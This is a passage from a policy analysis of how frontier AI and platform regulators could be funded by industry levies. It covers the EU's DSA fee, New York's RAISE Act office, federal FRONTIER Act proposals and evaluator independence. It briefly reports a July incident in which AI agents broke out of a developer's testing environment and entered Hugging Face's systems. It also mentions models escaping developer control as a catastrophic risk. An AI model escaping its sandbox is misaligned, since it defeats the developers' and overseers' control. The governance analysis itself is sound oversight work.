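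The number of pending cases over the fee rose from two in November 2024 to eleven in March 2026, with Google, Amazon, the fashion retailer Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat also suing. The companies have kept paying, and the Commission had no unpaid fees to recover by the March 2026 report. Meta paid its 2024 fee eight days late, with interest. The Commission has not had to bargain with the companies that pay the fee, but it could still have to recalculate several years of bills if it loses on the cap or the redistribution rule.

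### What the fee has paid for

The Commission's DSA team grew from 29 people in March 2023 to 69 that December, before any fee money was available. Staff on the tasks the fee covers rose from about 36 full-time equivalents in 2023 to 81 in 2024 and 138 in 2025. The Commission plans to have 270 in 2027. Two-thirds of the 2025 staff were contract agents, who cost about half as much as permanent officials and temporary agents.

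The Commission has collected fees faster than it has hired staff. It recruited 80 people in 2025, but later in the year than planned, which accounts for about half of that year's surplus. The UK's Financial Services Authority had a similar delay in hiring after Northern Rock collapsed.

About half of the €42.6 million spent in 2025 went on non-staff costs. The largest item was €5 million for the EU's intellectual property office, which advises on infringements on the platforms. In 2024 the Commission paid its research centre on algorithms €7 million for technical help with investigations.

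Enforcement also grew. The Commission had opened 10 formal proceedings by the end of 2024 and 19 by the end of 2025. In December 2025 it imposed its first DSA fine, of €120 million, on X. It announced preliminary findings against TikTok in November 2026 (European Commission, 2026) and against Meta over scam advertisements in early December (Stanciuc, 2026).

These figures don't show that the fee made enforcement stronger. The Commission gained its powers and its fee income at nearly the same time, so there is no earlier period of enforcement without the fee to compare. The EU budget could also have paid for the same staff. Some experts still see an enforcement gap and want a separate European digital agency, according to Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026).

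There is no clear sign that the fee made the Commission lenient, either. The Commission imposed its first fine on a company that had reportedly paid nothing in 2023, but it has also pursued Meta, which has been one of the largest payers. Companies have much more to gain from avoiding a fine than from lowering the fee. For a company whose profit is a tenth of its revenue, the maximum fine is 1,200 times the maximum yearly fee.

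### ChatGPT and the AI Office

The fee will soon apply to OpenAI, a leading AI developer. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web to answer users' questions (Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026)). ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply, so OpenAI's first full-year bill should come at the end of 2027. The cap on that bill will depend on the company's profit in 2026. If OpenAI made a loss that year, it will owe nothing, regardless of how many Europeans use ChatGPT, and the profitable platforms will pay for its supervision.

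The Commission can spend this money only on its DSA work. The AI Office, which the Commission set up within its own departments in 2024 and funds from the EU budget, is responsible for supervising the models behind services like ChatGPT. The AI Act, as adopted that year, lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models but contains no supervisory fee like the DSA's. Under that text, the Commission can charge OpenAI for supervising ChatGPT as a search engine, but not for supervising the underlying model.

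## New York's office for frontier AI developers

From January 2027, New York will charge the largest AI developers for oversight of their models, which the European Commission's fee does not cover. Under the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the charge will fund an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The levy applies only to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or started to train such a model and whose revenue,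 including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

### What section 1428 requires

The Act sets out the levy in a single sentence. Under section 1428, in the text published by the New York State Senate, the Department assesses large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the Act, including indirect costs. A developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has paid its share and filed a disclosure statement that identifies its main owners and contacts.

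The Act sets neither a total for the fees nor a cap on them. The Department bills developers for the cost of administering the Act, so the main legal limit is that charges must match costs, as at the OCC. That limit could cause disputes because the office will also do other work. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to coordinate the state's policy on online safety, including social media and chatbots. Developers owe nothing for that work, but they owe a share of common expenses such as rent, computer systems and managers' pay, and the Act sets no method for calculating that share.

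Legislators may also help decide the total. Kaitlin Asrow, the Department's acting superintendent, presented DIGIT to them in February 2026 as part of the governor's proposed budget (Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). If legislators can limit what the office spends, developers could lobby them to keep the office small, as Fannie Mae did with OFHEO.

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act does not specify in proportion to what. The Department could divide the cost by revenue, computing power or users in New York, or charge every developer the same amount. DIGIT can adopt whatever regulations it needs to implement the Act, so it could settle the question by regulation. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that California's similar law gives its agency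 no such broad power.

The penalty for not paying is unclear. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a late payer "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean that the developer pays double or only what it already owed. DWT describes the provision as recovery of unpaid assessments, in which case a developer would lose little by paying late. A separate penalty of $1,000 a day applies to missing or false disclosure statements. Over a year it would come to $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company that owes the levy.

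The ban on operating without paying is a much bigger threat, at least on paper, but the Act gives DIGIT no explicit power to shut down a model. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for failures to publish or report, false statements and breaches of a developer's own safety framework, not for unpaid bills. The state would probably have to go to court under some other law to enforce the ban.

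### What the office inherits from financial supervision

The Department already charges banks and insurers for their supervision. It bills them five times a year, in amounts based on their size, according to Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense*. Four of the bills are quarterly, and the fifth is a final assessment that presumably corrects them once the Department knows its actual costs.

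Blockworks' *NY Authorities To Collect More Fees From Crypto Companies* describes a proposal to extend this system to cryptocurrency companies. The Department later did so under a provision in the state's budget for fiscal 2023. Crypto is the closest precedent for DIGIT because it was also a new technology with few companies to pay the fees. Only 25 companies held New York's crypto licence in 2020.

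Asrow told legislators that the Department had tripled the number of people regulating crypto and collected more than $200 million through enforcement since 2022. She ran the crypto team, so she was not a neutral judge of it, and she did not say how much of the growth the levy paid for. Still, her figures are some evidence that the Department can, within a few years, build a team of specialists in an industry it also charges.

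DIGIT therefore belongs to a department with experience in billing companies and handling their confidential information. The Department has also regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, which is relevant to the theft of AI models. But DIGIT lacks the large number of payers that makes a levy on banks and insurers fairly stable, and the RAISE Act doesn't tie a developer's bill to its size.

### What a developer might pay

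Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and developers pay equal shares. Five developers would pay $2 million each, and eight would pay $1.25 million each. A $2 million fee would be 0.4% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, but 0.004% for one with revenue of $50 billion.

Charging by revenue would be gentler on the smaller companies but would make the office depend heavily on the largest. Here is how the same $10 million would fall on five invented companies:

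| Company | Revenue, including affiliates | Equal shares | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 billion | $2 million | $7.5 million |
| B | $70 billion | $2 million | $1.75 million |
| C | $20 billion | $2 million | $500,000 |
| D | $9 billion | $2 million | $225,000 |
| E | $1 billion | $2 million | $25,000 |

Company A might earn most of its money from advertising or online shopping and still pay three-quarters of the bill. If it stopped paying and the office's costs stayed the same, the other four companies' bills would quadruple, whereas they would rise by a quarter if all five had been paying equal shares.

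The levy falls on a small number of developers under either method. Even with eight equal payers, each would supply 12.5% of it, about the same share as Washington Mutual supplied to the Office of Thrift Supervision in some years. But New York avoids one weakness of the EU's fee, because a developer with high revenue and no profit still has to pay.

### Duties and likely capacity

The RAISE Act relies mostly on developers describing their own safety measures. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. It must then follow the framework and report on each new model it releases.

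DIGIT's job is to receive and review information. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours. The largest developers must also send it a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. DIGIT must keep these reports secure and maintain a public list of registered developers. From January 2028, it must also publish an annual report with any legal changes it recommends.

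DIGIT's powers fall well short of a bank supervisor's. The Act doesn't explicitly let DIGIT inspect a developer's offices, test a model or order a change in how a developer works. The quarterly documents are summaries that the developers write themselves. DIGIT can use its rulemaking power to require more reporting, but it would still depend on what developers choose to include.

Ten million dollars a year would probably be enough for these limited duties. If DIGIT spent three-quarters of it on staff, as the OCC does, and each post cost $300,000, about the same as at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it could employ 25 people. Eight developers would send it 32 quarterly summaries a year, just over one per employee. The number of incident reports is harder to predict, and a serious incident could occupy much of the office for weeks.

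Recruiting the right 25 people would be harder than paying for them. Staff have to judge whether a developer's summary leaves out an important risk, and the people best able to do so can earn far more working for those developers. The OCC is exempt from the federal pay scale, but the RAISE Act gives New York's office no similar exemption from state pay rules.

A levy may at least spare DIGIT the lack of dedicated funding and staff that is common in state governments' AI work. In a November 2026 survey of state governments, 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% named insufficient staffing as a major challenge, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Most respondents direct their own government's use of AI, though, so they are only a rough comparison for a regulator.

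States could also save some effort by sharing what they learn. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that they could exchange confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use.

### Preparations for January 2027

DIGIT has had little time to prepare. Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, just over three months before the law takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That experience suits an office that has to write rules and set up a register, but DIGIT will also need people who understand how developers train and test models.

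The office opened registration in November, and large developers have until 1 January to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The levy provision takes effect the same day, so the office has had to prepare using other money. The European Commission was in the same position when it began enforcing the Digital Services Act.

The attorney general's office, a separate agency, will enforce the RAISE Act. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead this work, headed by Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office. The unit will also help enforce other state laws, such as one on how chatbots respond to users who express suicidal thoughts.

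This division of labour reduces the risk that levies will make New York lenient, because the attorney general pursues fines and her office does not collect the levy. But the separation is incomplete because DIGIT receives the confidential reports first. The Act only requires DIGIT to consider passing them to the attorney general, so if DIGIT is timid, it could keep a problem from reaching her prosecutors.

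Political control may matter more than the fees here, as it did at the OCC. DIGIT reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom Hochul chose. Hochul wants strict oversight, but a later governor who hoped to attract AI companies could leave posts empty, and the developers would then pay less. The Act would still require DIGIT to review incident reports and publish its annual report, but it doesn't set a minimum number of staff.

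### A testing centre outside the levy

New York is paying for some technical expertise separately. On 10 November Hochul announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which will test frontier systems independently and train safety experts (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). Its researchers will examine, among other things, whether people can manipulate AI systems into producing dangerous results (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026).

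The centre appears to have grown out of one with nearly the same name that the state announced in January at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). Hoodline's *New York Unveils Nation's First Independent AI Research Center at SUNY Binghamton* (2026) reported that the Binghamton centre had $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million from SUNY. That $55 million would cover an office costing $10 million a year for five and a half years.

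Because this money doesn't come from the levy, developers can't cut the centre's funding by disputing their bills. But donors can stop giving, and the RAISE Act gives the centre's researchers no right to see a developer's unreleased models. They may be able to test only models that developers have already released or agree to show them, while some of the reports DIGIT receives are about models used only inside the companies.

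### Proposals to give the office more power

At the end of October, legislators Andrew Gounardes and Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, which would make DIGIT much more like a supervisor. Examiners licensed by the state would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses to train models or automate AI research, if this was necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

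Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the examiners would need the same technical background as the companies' researchers. He pointed to an incident in July, when AI agents broke out of a developer's internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Outside researchers had limited access to company information and only a few days to investigate.

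The examiners' independence would depend largely on who chose and paid them. If each developer could hire its own examiner, one who wrote a harsh report might lose the next contract, much as the Office of Thrift Supervision risked losing a bank to another supervisor. DIGIT could reduce this risk by assigning examiners itself and paying them out of the levy.

The new powers would also cost much more to use. Deciding whether a developer should train its next model with less computing power requires a deeper understanding of that model than reviewing a summary does, and the developer would probably contest the decision in court. A budget of $10 million might then be too small.

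The bill would also replace the law's revenue threshold with a spending threshold, covering companies that had spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years. This would bring in well-funded companies that have not yet released a product, and they would help fund the office if the levy used the same definition.

### Could developers escape the levy?

The Trump administration wants to stop states from regulating AI in ways it considers burdensome. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge such laws, and DWT thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. In September a White House official told Newsday that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". The blog post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, about one federal bill, describes how Congress could also override the Act.

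If a court or Congress removed the Act's obligations, DIGIT would have no costs to charge for and would lose its income from every developer at once, however it divided its costs among them. A federal reporting rule that left the Act in place would be much less disruptive. DIGIT could accept compliance with that rule in place of its own incident reporting, and it would still receive copies of the reports and charge for its work.

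A developer acting alone would find it hard to avoid paying. The Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so a company that moved its office to another state would still be covered if it kept its New York customers. A company that earned $1 billion a year, 5% of it in New York, would have to give up $50 million in annual revenue to avoid a $2 million fee. A limit on its computing power would be a much stronger reason to leave, so the threat of departure could become more serious if RAISE Act 2.0 passes.

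Companies can also stay outside the law without leaving New York. A company that has never started training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations owes no fee, however capable its models are. If better methods let developers build powerful models with less computing power, the number of companies that need supervision could grow without any increase in the number that pay.

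## Designing a levy for a national frontier AI regulator

A national regulator that tested models itself and could order changes would cost far more than New York's office, which will mostly read what developers send it. Taxpayers currently fund the government bodies that test frontier models in the United States and the United Kingdom, and neither can order a developer to change anything.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is an office of the US Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the department renamed it in 2025, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is voluntary. The British AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department and started in 2023 with £100 million of public money.

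### What the federal bills would charge

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would establish CAISI in law and give it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Later that month a House committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation lets Congress appropriate money later but doesn't supply any.

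Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft in July with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which does include a fee. Large frontier developers would pay the cost of a public register of developers, and a company that didn't pay would owe $10,000 a day, ten times New York's daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also have to write safety rules, license private evaluators and review incident reports, but the bill as introduced provides no money for this work. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post. The bill's sponsors also expect it to override New York's RAISE Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, so it could replace a levy that funds oversight with one that funds only the register.

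Developers would pay for most of the checking directly. Each large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The very largest, those with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, would also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the framework was good enough. Verifiers would report at least every six months.

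The bill has some protections against flattering reports. A developer can't make an auditor's fee depend on the result. The verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first. The Under Secretary can also order another assessment or revoke a verifier's licence. But the developer still chooses the verifier, and there are so few very large developers that a verifier who lost a client over a harsh report might not find another. The bill also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so the risk of losing their licence is the main check on them.

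Other legislation also leaves developers room to choose. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys these laws and bills. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. California's system is voluntary for developers. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence under that draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), so the government would have none to revoke if an evaluator was too lenient with a client.

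### A compulsory fund or a tax

Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. They compare the present market to credit ratings before 2008, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they didn't like the rating.

Under one proposal, a law would require companies to pay in advance into a shared fund. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect the money, assign an evaluator to each job and pay for completed work, whatever the findings. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and the fees. The fund would keep a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block its use.

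The fees would vary with the amount of work expected, based on factors such as the number of model families and how hard they are to test. The proposal does not estimate the total cost or work out what would happen if only a handful of companies paid. All four researchers are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and evaluators would gain if their services became compulsory, though this doesn't make the argument about conflicts of interest any less valid.

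They also argue, citing the economist Steven Shavell, that companies know more than anyone else about the risks they create but may spend too little on reducing them. This supports making companies pay for the harm they cause more than it supports a flat levy, which would charge careful and careless developers the same. To reward care, the fee would have to fall when an evaluation went well, which would give developers another reason to contest the findings.

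Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, propose a tax instead, to discourage harmful activity, share out AI's gains and costs, and provide steady money for oversight. Tax authorities already know how to assess, collect and audit payments, so a tax could start sooner than a new regulator's billing system.

A tax also has a political advantage in the United States. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but Congress can pass taxes by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation.

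However, Senate rules exclude provisions from reconciliation bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, so such a bill might raise money for a regulator but be unable to give it its powers. Congress can also use reconciliation to cut a regulator's funding, as it did in 2025 when it nearly halved the maximum income of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Tax revenue normally goes to the Treasury, and a regulator would still need Congress to let it spend the money. A tax would therefore give the government steady revenue without giving the regulator a steady budget. Congress could solve this by permanently earmarking the revenue for the regulator, and the tax would then work much like a levy.

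### Drug user fees and their deadlines

Proposals to regulate AI like medicines predate the current bills. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt called for a federal agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until it had reviewed them. In *Safe before sale* (2023), Stein and Dunlop drew lessons for AI from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Kalkar and colleagues cite the FDA's fees as a precedent for making companies pay to have their products checked.

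The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 introduced industry fees to speed up FDA reviews, which were taking years. A company now pays one fee when it applies for approval and another each year for the drugs it sells. It owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the agency doesn't lose that money by rejecting it.

Drug companies have more influence over the terms of the fees they pay the FDA. The law authorising the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry's trade groups over how much companies will pay and what they will get in return. They mainly get faster decisions. The FDA's current goals include deciding on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them. The agency must also consult patients and consumer groups, but they don't pay the fees. If Congress let the fees lapse,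 the FDA would have to lay off reviewers, which puts it under pressure to reach a deal.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) tested whether the deadlines affected the quality of decisions. Approvals bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before their deadline as for drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.3 to about 28. FDA staff disputed the data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

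These drugs may have been harder cases that would have caused more problems anyway. Faster reviews also save lives when the drugs work. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that quicker access to drugs under the Act saved at least twice as many years of life as unsafe drugs could have taken. The deadlines may therefore have been worthwhile overall, even if they made some decisions worse.

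The deadline could weaken a review here, rather than the fee itself, and a legislature could also impose a deadline on an agency funded by taxpayers. But companies obtained these deadlines by bargaining over fees. A frontier AI regulator that had to renegotiate its levy with five developers every few years would be in a weaker position than the FDA, which can use the competing interests of many companies to its advantage.

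The deadlines would also be much tighter. Leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, as Kalkar and colleagues note, so a developer would have replaced its model several times before a ten-month review ended. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal that would let developers release a model if CAISI had not finished its review by the deadline. A drug company still has to wait for a decision when its review runs late. Under the proposed rule, an AI developer would gain if the regulator had too few staff to finish on time, because it could release its model before the review was complete.

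### The audit regulator's budget

Kalkar and colleagues' other main precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit public companies. Listed companies and securities brokers pay its "accounting support fee", and they can face legal action if they don't. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the PCAOB's budget and its fee every year.

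The PCAOB's funding model separates several roles that other supervisors combine. The audit firms it inspects don't pay the support fee, the companies that pay it don't approve the budget, and Congress doesn't vote on the total. The PCAOB also sets its staff's pay, because they are not federal employees.

Two features of the PCAOB's fee would be hard to reproduce in AI. The PCAOB divides it among thousands of companies, broadly by their stock market value, so few of them could damage its funding by leaving. The companies that pay are also separate from the audit firms it inspects, though a company might like a lenient auditor. A frontier AI regulator would have to charge the same few developers it examined.

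The SEC's approval also doesn't protect the PCAOB from politics. The President appoints the SEC's members, and they appoint the PCAOB's. In 2021 the SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman after a change of president. In 2025 the House passed a reconciliation bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it broke the rule against provisions whose budget effects are merely incidental.

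### A $200 million regulator with five payers

Suppose a national regulator costs $200 million a year, twice what the June draft would give CAISI, and five invented developers share the cost. They have the same revenues as in the New York example, but here they also differ in the computing power they use for training and in whether they make a profit.

| Developer | Revenue | Share of training compute | Profit |
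|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 billion | 30% | $90 billion |
| B | $70 billion | 20% | $10 billion |
| C | $20 billion | 35% | Loss |
| D | $9 billion | 10% | Loss |
| E | $1 billion | 5% | Loss |

Each method of charging gives a very different result (bills in millions of dollars):

| Charged by | A | B | C | D | E | Largest share | Other bills if the largest payer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
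| Equal shares | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20% | Rise by 25% |
| Revenue | 150 | 35 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 75% | Quadruple |
| Training compute | 60 | 40 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 35% | Rise by 54% |
| Profit | 180 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% | B's rises tenfold |

The last column assumes that the regulator's costs stay the same when a developer exits. If the regulator spent $100 million on shared expertise and $20 million on examining each developer, an exit would reduce its costs to $180 million. The remaining developers' bills would then rise by 12.5% if the levy were split equally and by 38% if it were based on training compute. They would still be 3.6 times as high as before if it were based on revenue, and B's bill would be nine times as high if it were based on profit.

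Equal shares make the regulator least dependent on any one company, but E would pay 4% of its revenue and A about 0.01%. Equal shares also reward mergers. If C and D merged, their combined bill would fall from $80 million to $50 million, and the other three would each pay $10 million more.

A levy based on training compute spreads the bill fairly widely in this example and has some connection to what the regulator examines. But a developer may train a very large model one year and little the next, so its bill could change sharply. The regulator would also rely on the developer's own records. As with New York's threshold, more efficient training methods would reduce the fees for some dangerous models.

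Profit is the worst basis for the levy because three of the five developers would pay nothing, including C, which uses the most computing power. The profit-based cap on the European Union's platform fee has the same flaw.

A levy on quarterly profit would have raised nothing from Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI developers, in the third quarter of 2026. According to Fortune's November 2026 report on its securities filing, the company had revenue of $17 billion that quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mainly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes.

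Anthropic could easily afford the regulator. Its revenue that quarter averaged about $185 million a day, so it took in the regulator's annual costs of $200 million in little more than a day. Paying a fifth of those costs would have taken $10 million that quarter, or 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue, and increased its operating loss by less than 2%.

### Caps and reserves

A cap could protect smaller developers. Suppose the regulator charges developers equal shares but caps each payment at 0.1% of the developer's revenue, and developers below their caps cover the shortfall. E would pay $1 million, D $9 million, C $20 million, B $70 million and A $100 million. A would pay half the total, compared with three-quarters if the regulator charged by revenue alone.

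If A then left, the other four could pay no more than $100 million in total under the cap. A reserve of $200 million, one year's spending, would cover the gap for two years if spending stayed the same. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency holds a larger reserve relative to its spending, but it took years to build. A new regulator would need extra fees or an initial grant to fund its reserve. Congress could also agree in advance to make up any shortfall.

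Capping each developer's share of the total would help less. If no company could pay more than 30%, three companies could cover only 90% of the budget. With only five payers, the regulator would depend heavily on some of them under any formula.

A levy could also be based on spending on AI development, which the FRONTIER Act uses in its definition of a large developer. As *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out, this would cover laboratories that spend heavily before they earn much. But the bill includes security and evaluation costs in this spending, so a levy on the total would charge a developer more for testing its models carefully. A law that used this basis should exclude those costs.

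### Budget control and pay

The legislature has to decide who approves the $200 million. If it votes on the sum every year, developers can lobby to reduce it, as Fannie Mae did with its regulator's budget. If the regulator's head decides alone, a president who wants less supervision can appoint someone to cut it. If another agency approves it, as with the PCAOB's budget, the decision is kept away from the developers, but the president can still influence it.

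A law could instead set the regulator's income for several years, with increases for inflation and for each new developer. To protect the regulator's work as well as its income, the law could also require a minimum number of examinations each year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's experience suggests that courts can enforce specific duties like these more easily than a general duty to supervise well.

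But AI changes faster than banking. A five-year budget that Congress set in October 2022 would have predated ChatGPT. The head of the regulator would therefore need some power to charge more after a serious incident or a sudden increase in the number of models, much as the Federal Housing Finance Agency can bill a company for extra enforcement work.

Pay levels will largely determine how many people the regulator can employ. If it spent three-quarters of its budget on staff, as the Comptroller does, it could employ 500 people at $300,000 each, including benefits, or 150 people at $1 million each. The rest would have to cover computing power for tests, among other expenses. Faivre and Cen observe that governments often struggle to compete with companies for AI experts, so the law would have to exempt the regulator from civil service pay scales.

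Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body that licenses evaluators might be outside government, partly to escape salary caps. But higher pay would not solve every recruitment problem. They report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Many of these people know one another and think about AI risks in similar ways. Rules against holding shares in a company under evaluation would address the financial conflict but not friendships or shared assumptions.

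### Who assigns the evaluators

A levy loses much of its value if developers can still choose who examines them, because they could move to a more lenient evaluator, much as American banks can switch charters.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators bid for each job by submitting a testing plan. A committee would first reject evaluators without the necessary skills or security, then compare the remaining bidders' prices and rotate the work where several qualified. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked expertise, but could not choose the replacement.

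Their scheme goes further than current British practice. The Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to pay for an independent review by a "skilled person", but either the regulator or the firm may appoint the reviewer.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would introduce private evaluators gradually. Government examiners would do most of the checking at first. Developers could choose accredited evaluators for some work but would also receive government-assigned audits. In the final phase, the government would assign one evaluator to each type of risk. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, also from the group, explains that the government must start because an independent private market doesn't yet exist.

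Government examiners may be the better choice for longer than that plan implies. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five laboratories to assess, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a private one. If half of a 500-person regulator worked on research and administration, 50 people would remain for each of the five developers, whereas the UK's former Financial Services Authority assigned six people to HSBC. Private evaluators would still be useful for specialised tests, and the levy could pay for them.

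Rotation also achieves little if only two or three organisations are qualified. Each would expect to return to the same developer soon, and a developer that disliked one could wait for the next. A regulator with its own staff could repeat some of the tests and compare the results.

### New entrants and relocation

Critics could object that a levy would protect the largest developers by making it more expensive to compete with them, and a badly designed levy would. The FRONTIER Act's lower threshold is revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion, both over three years. A company that only just crossed both would average about $17 million a year in revenue. If the levy were split equally and each share were $40 million, the company would owe more than twice its annual revenue.

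Even so, the objection applies to very few companies. Congressman Scott Franklin, who supports the FRONTIER Act, said it covers only a "handful of companies" and not start-ups (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). A business that spends more than $300 million a year on AI is not a start-up in the usual sense. If the levy were capped at 0.1% of revenue, such a business would pay about $17,000 a year, so the evaluations would burden it far more than the levy.

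The law's narrow scope reduces the number of companies that pay the levy. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Congress could widen the base by also charging cloud providers or large business users. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly charge organisations that adopt AI, once evaluators begin to cover those organisations. The regulator would then depend less on any one developer, but some of the companies paying would have little control over how a model behaves.

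Developers might also threaten to move. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on computing in one country could push it into another. A levy can avoid this by applying to any developer that serves customers in the country, as New York's does in the state, and by counting all of the developer's training compute or revenue. Leaving a market as large as the United States would cost most developers far more than a $40 million fee.

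A developer's threat to withdraw is more credible in a smaller country. If its sales there were $500 million, the same $40 million fee would take 8% of them, and the developer might withdraw its latest models or persuade ministers that it would. Smaller countries could reduce the cost by recognising one another's tests or sharing examiners.

### The case for taxpayers

Taxpayers could fund the whole regulator for about 60 cents per American per year. No developer could then threaten the regulator's income by leaving, merging or making a loss, and the regulator would not have to argue about how to measure training compute. Public funding is also reasonable in principle. If supervision is meant to prevent catastrophes that could kill people who have never used AI, it resembles national defence more than a service to the industry.

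The main argument against funding the regulator by appropriation is that an appropriation is easy to cut, and a regulator that has prevented a disaster has little to show for the money. Developers could also lobby against the appropriation, so public money would remove their power as payers but not their influence over Congress. Making taxpayers bear the cost is also hard to justify when one developer takes in that much in little more than a day.

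Congress can combine industry fees with public money. The FDA can use its drug fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set level, which stops legislators from using the fees to replace public money. Kalkar and colleagues also point to the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and keeps its reviewers independent of both.

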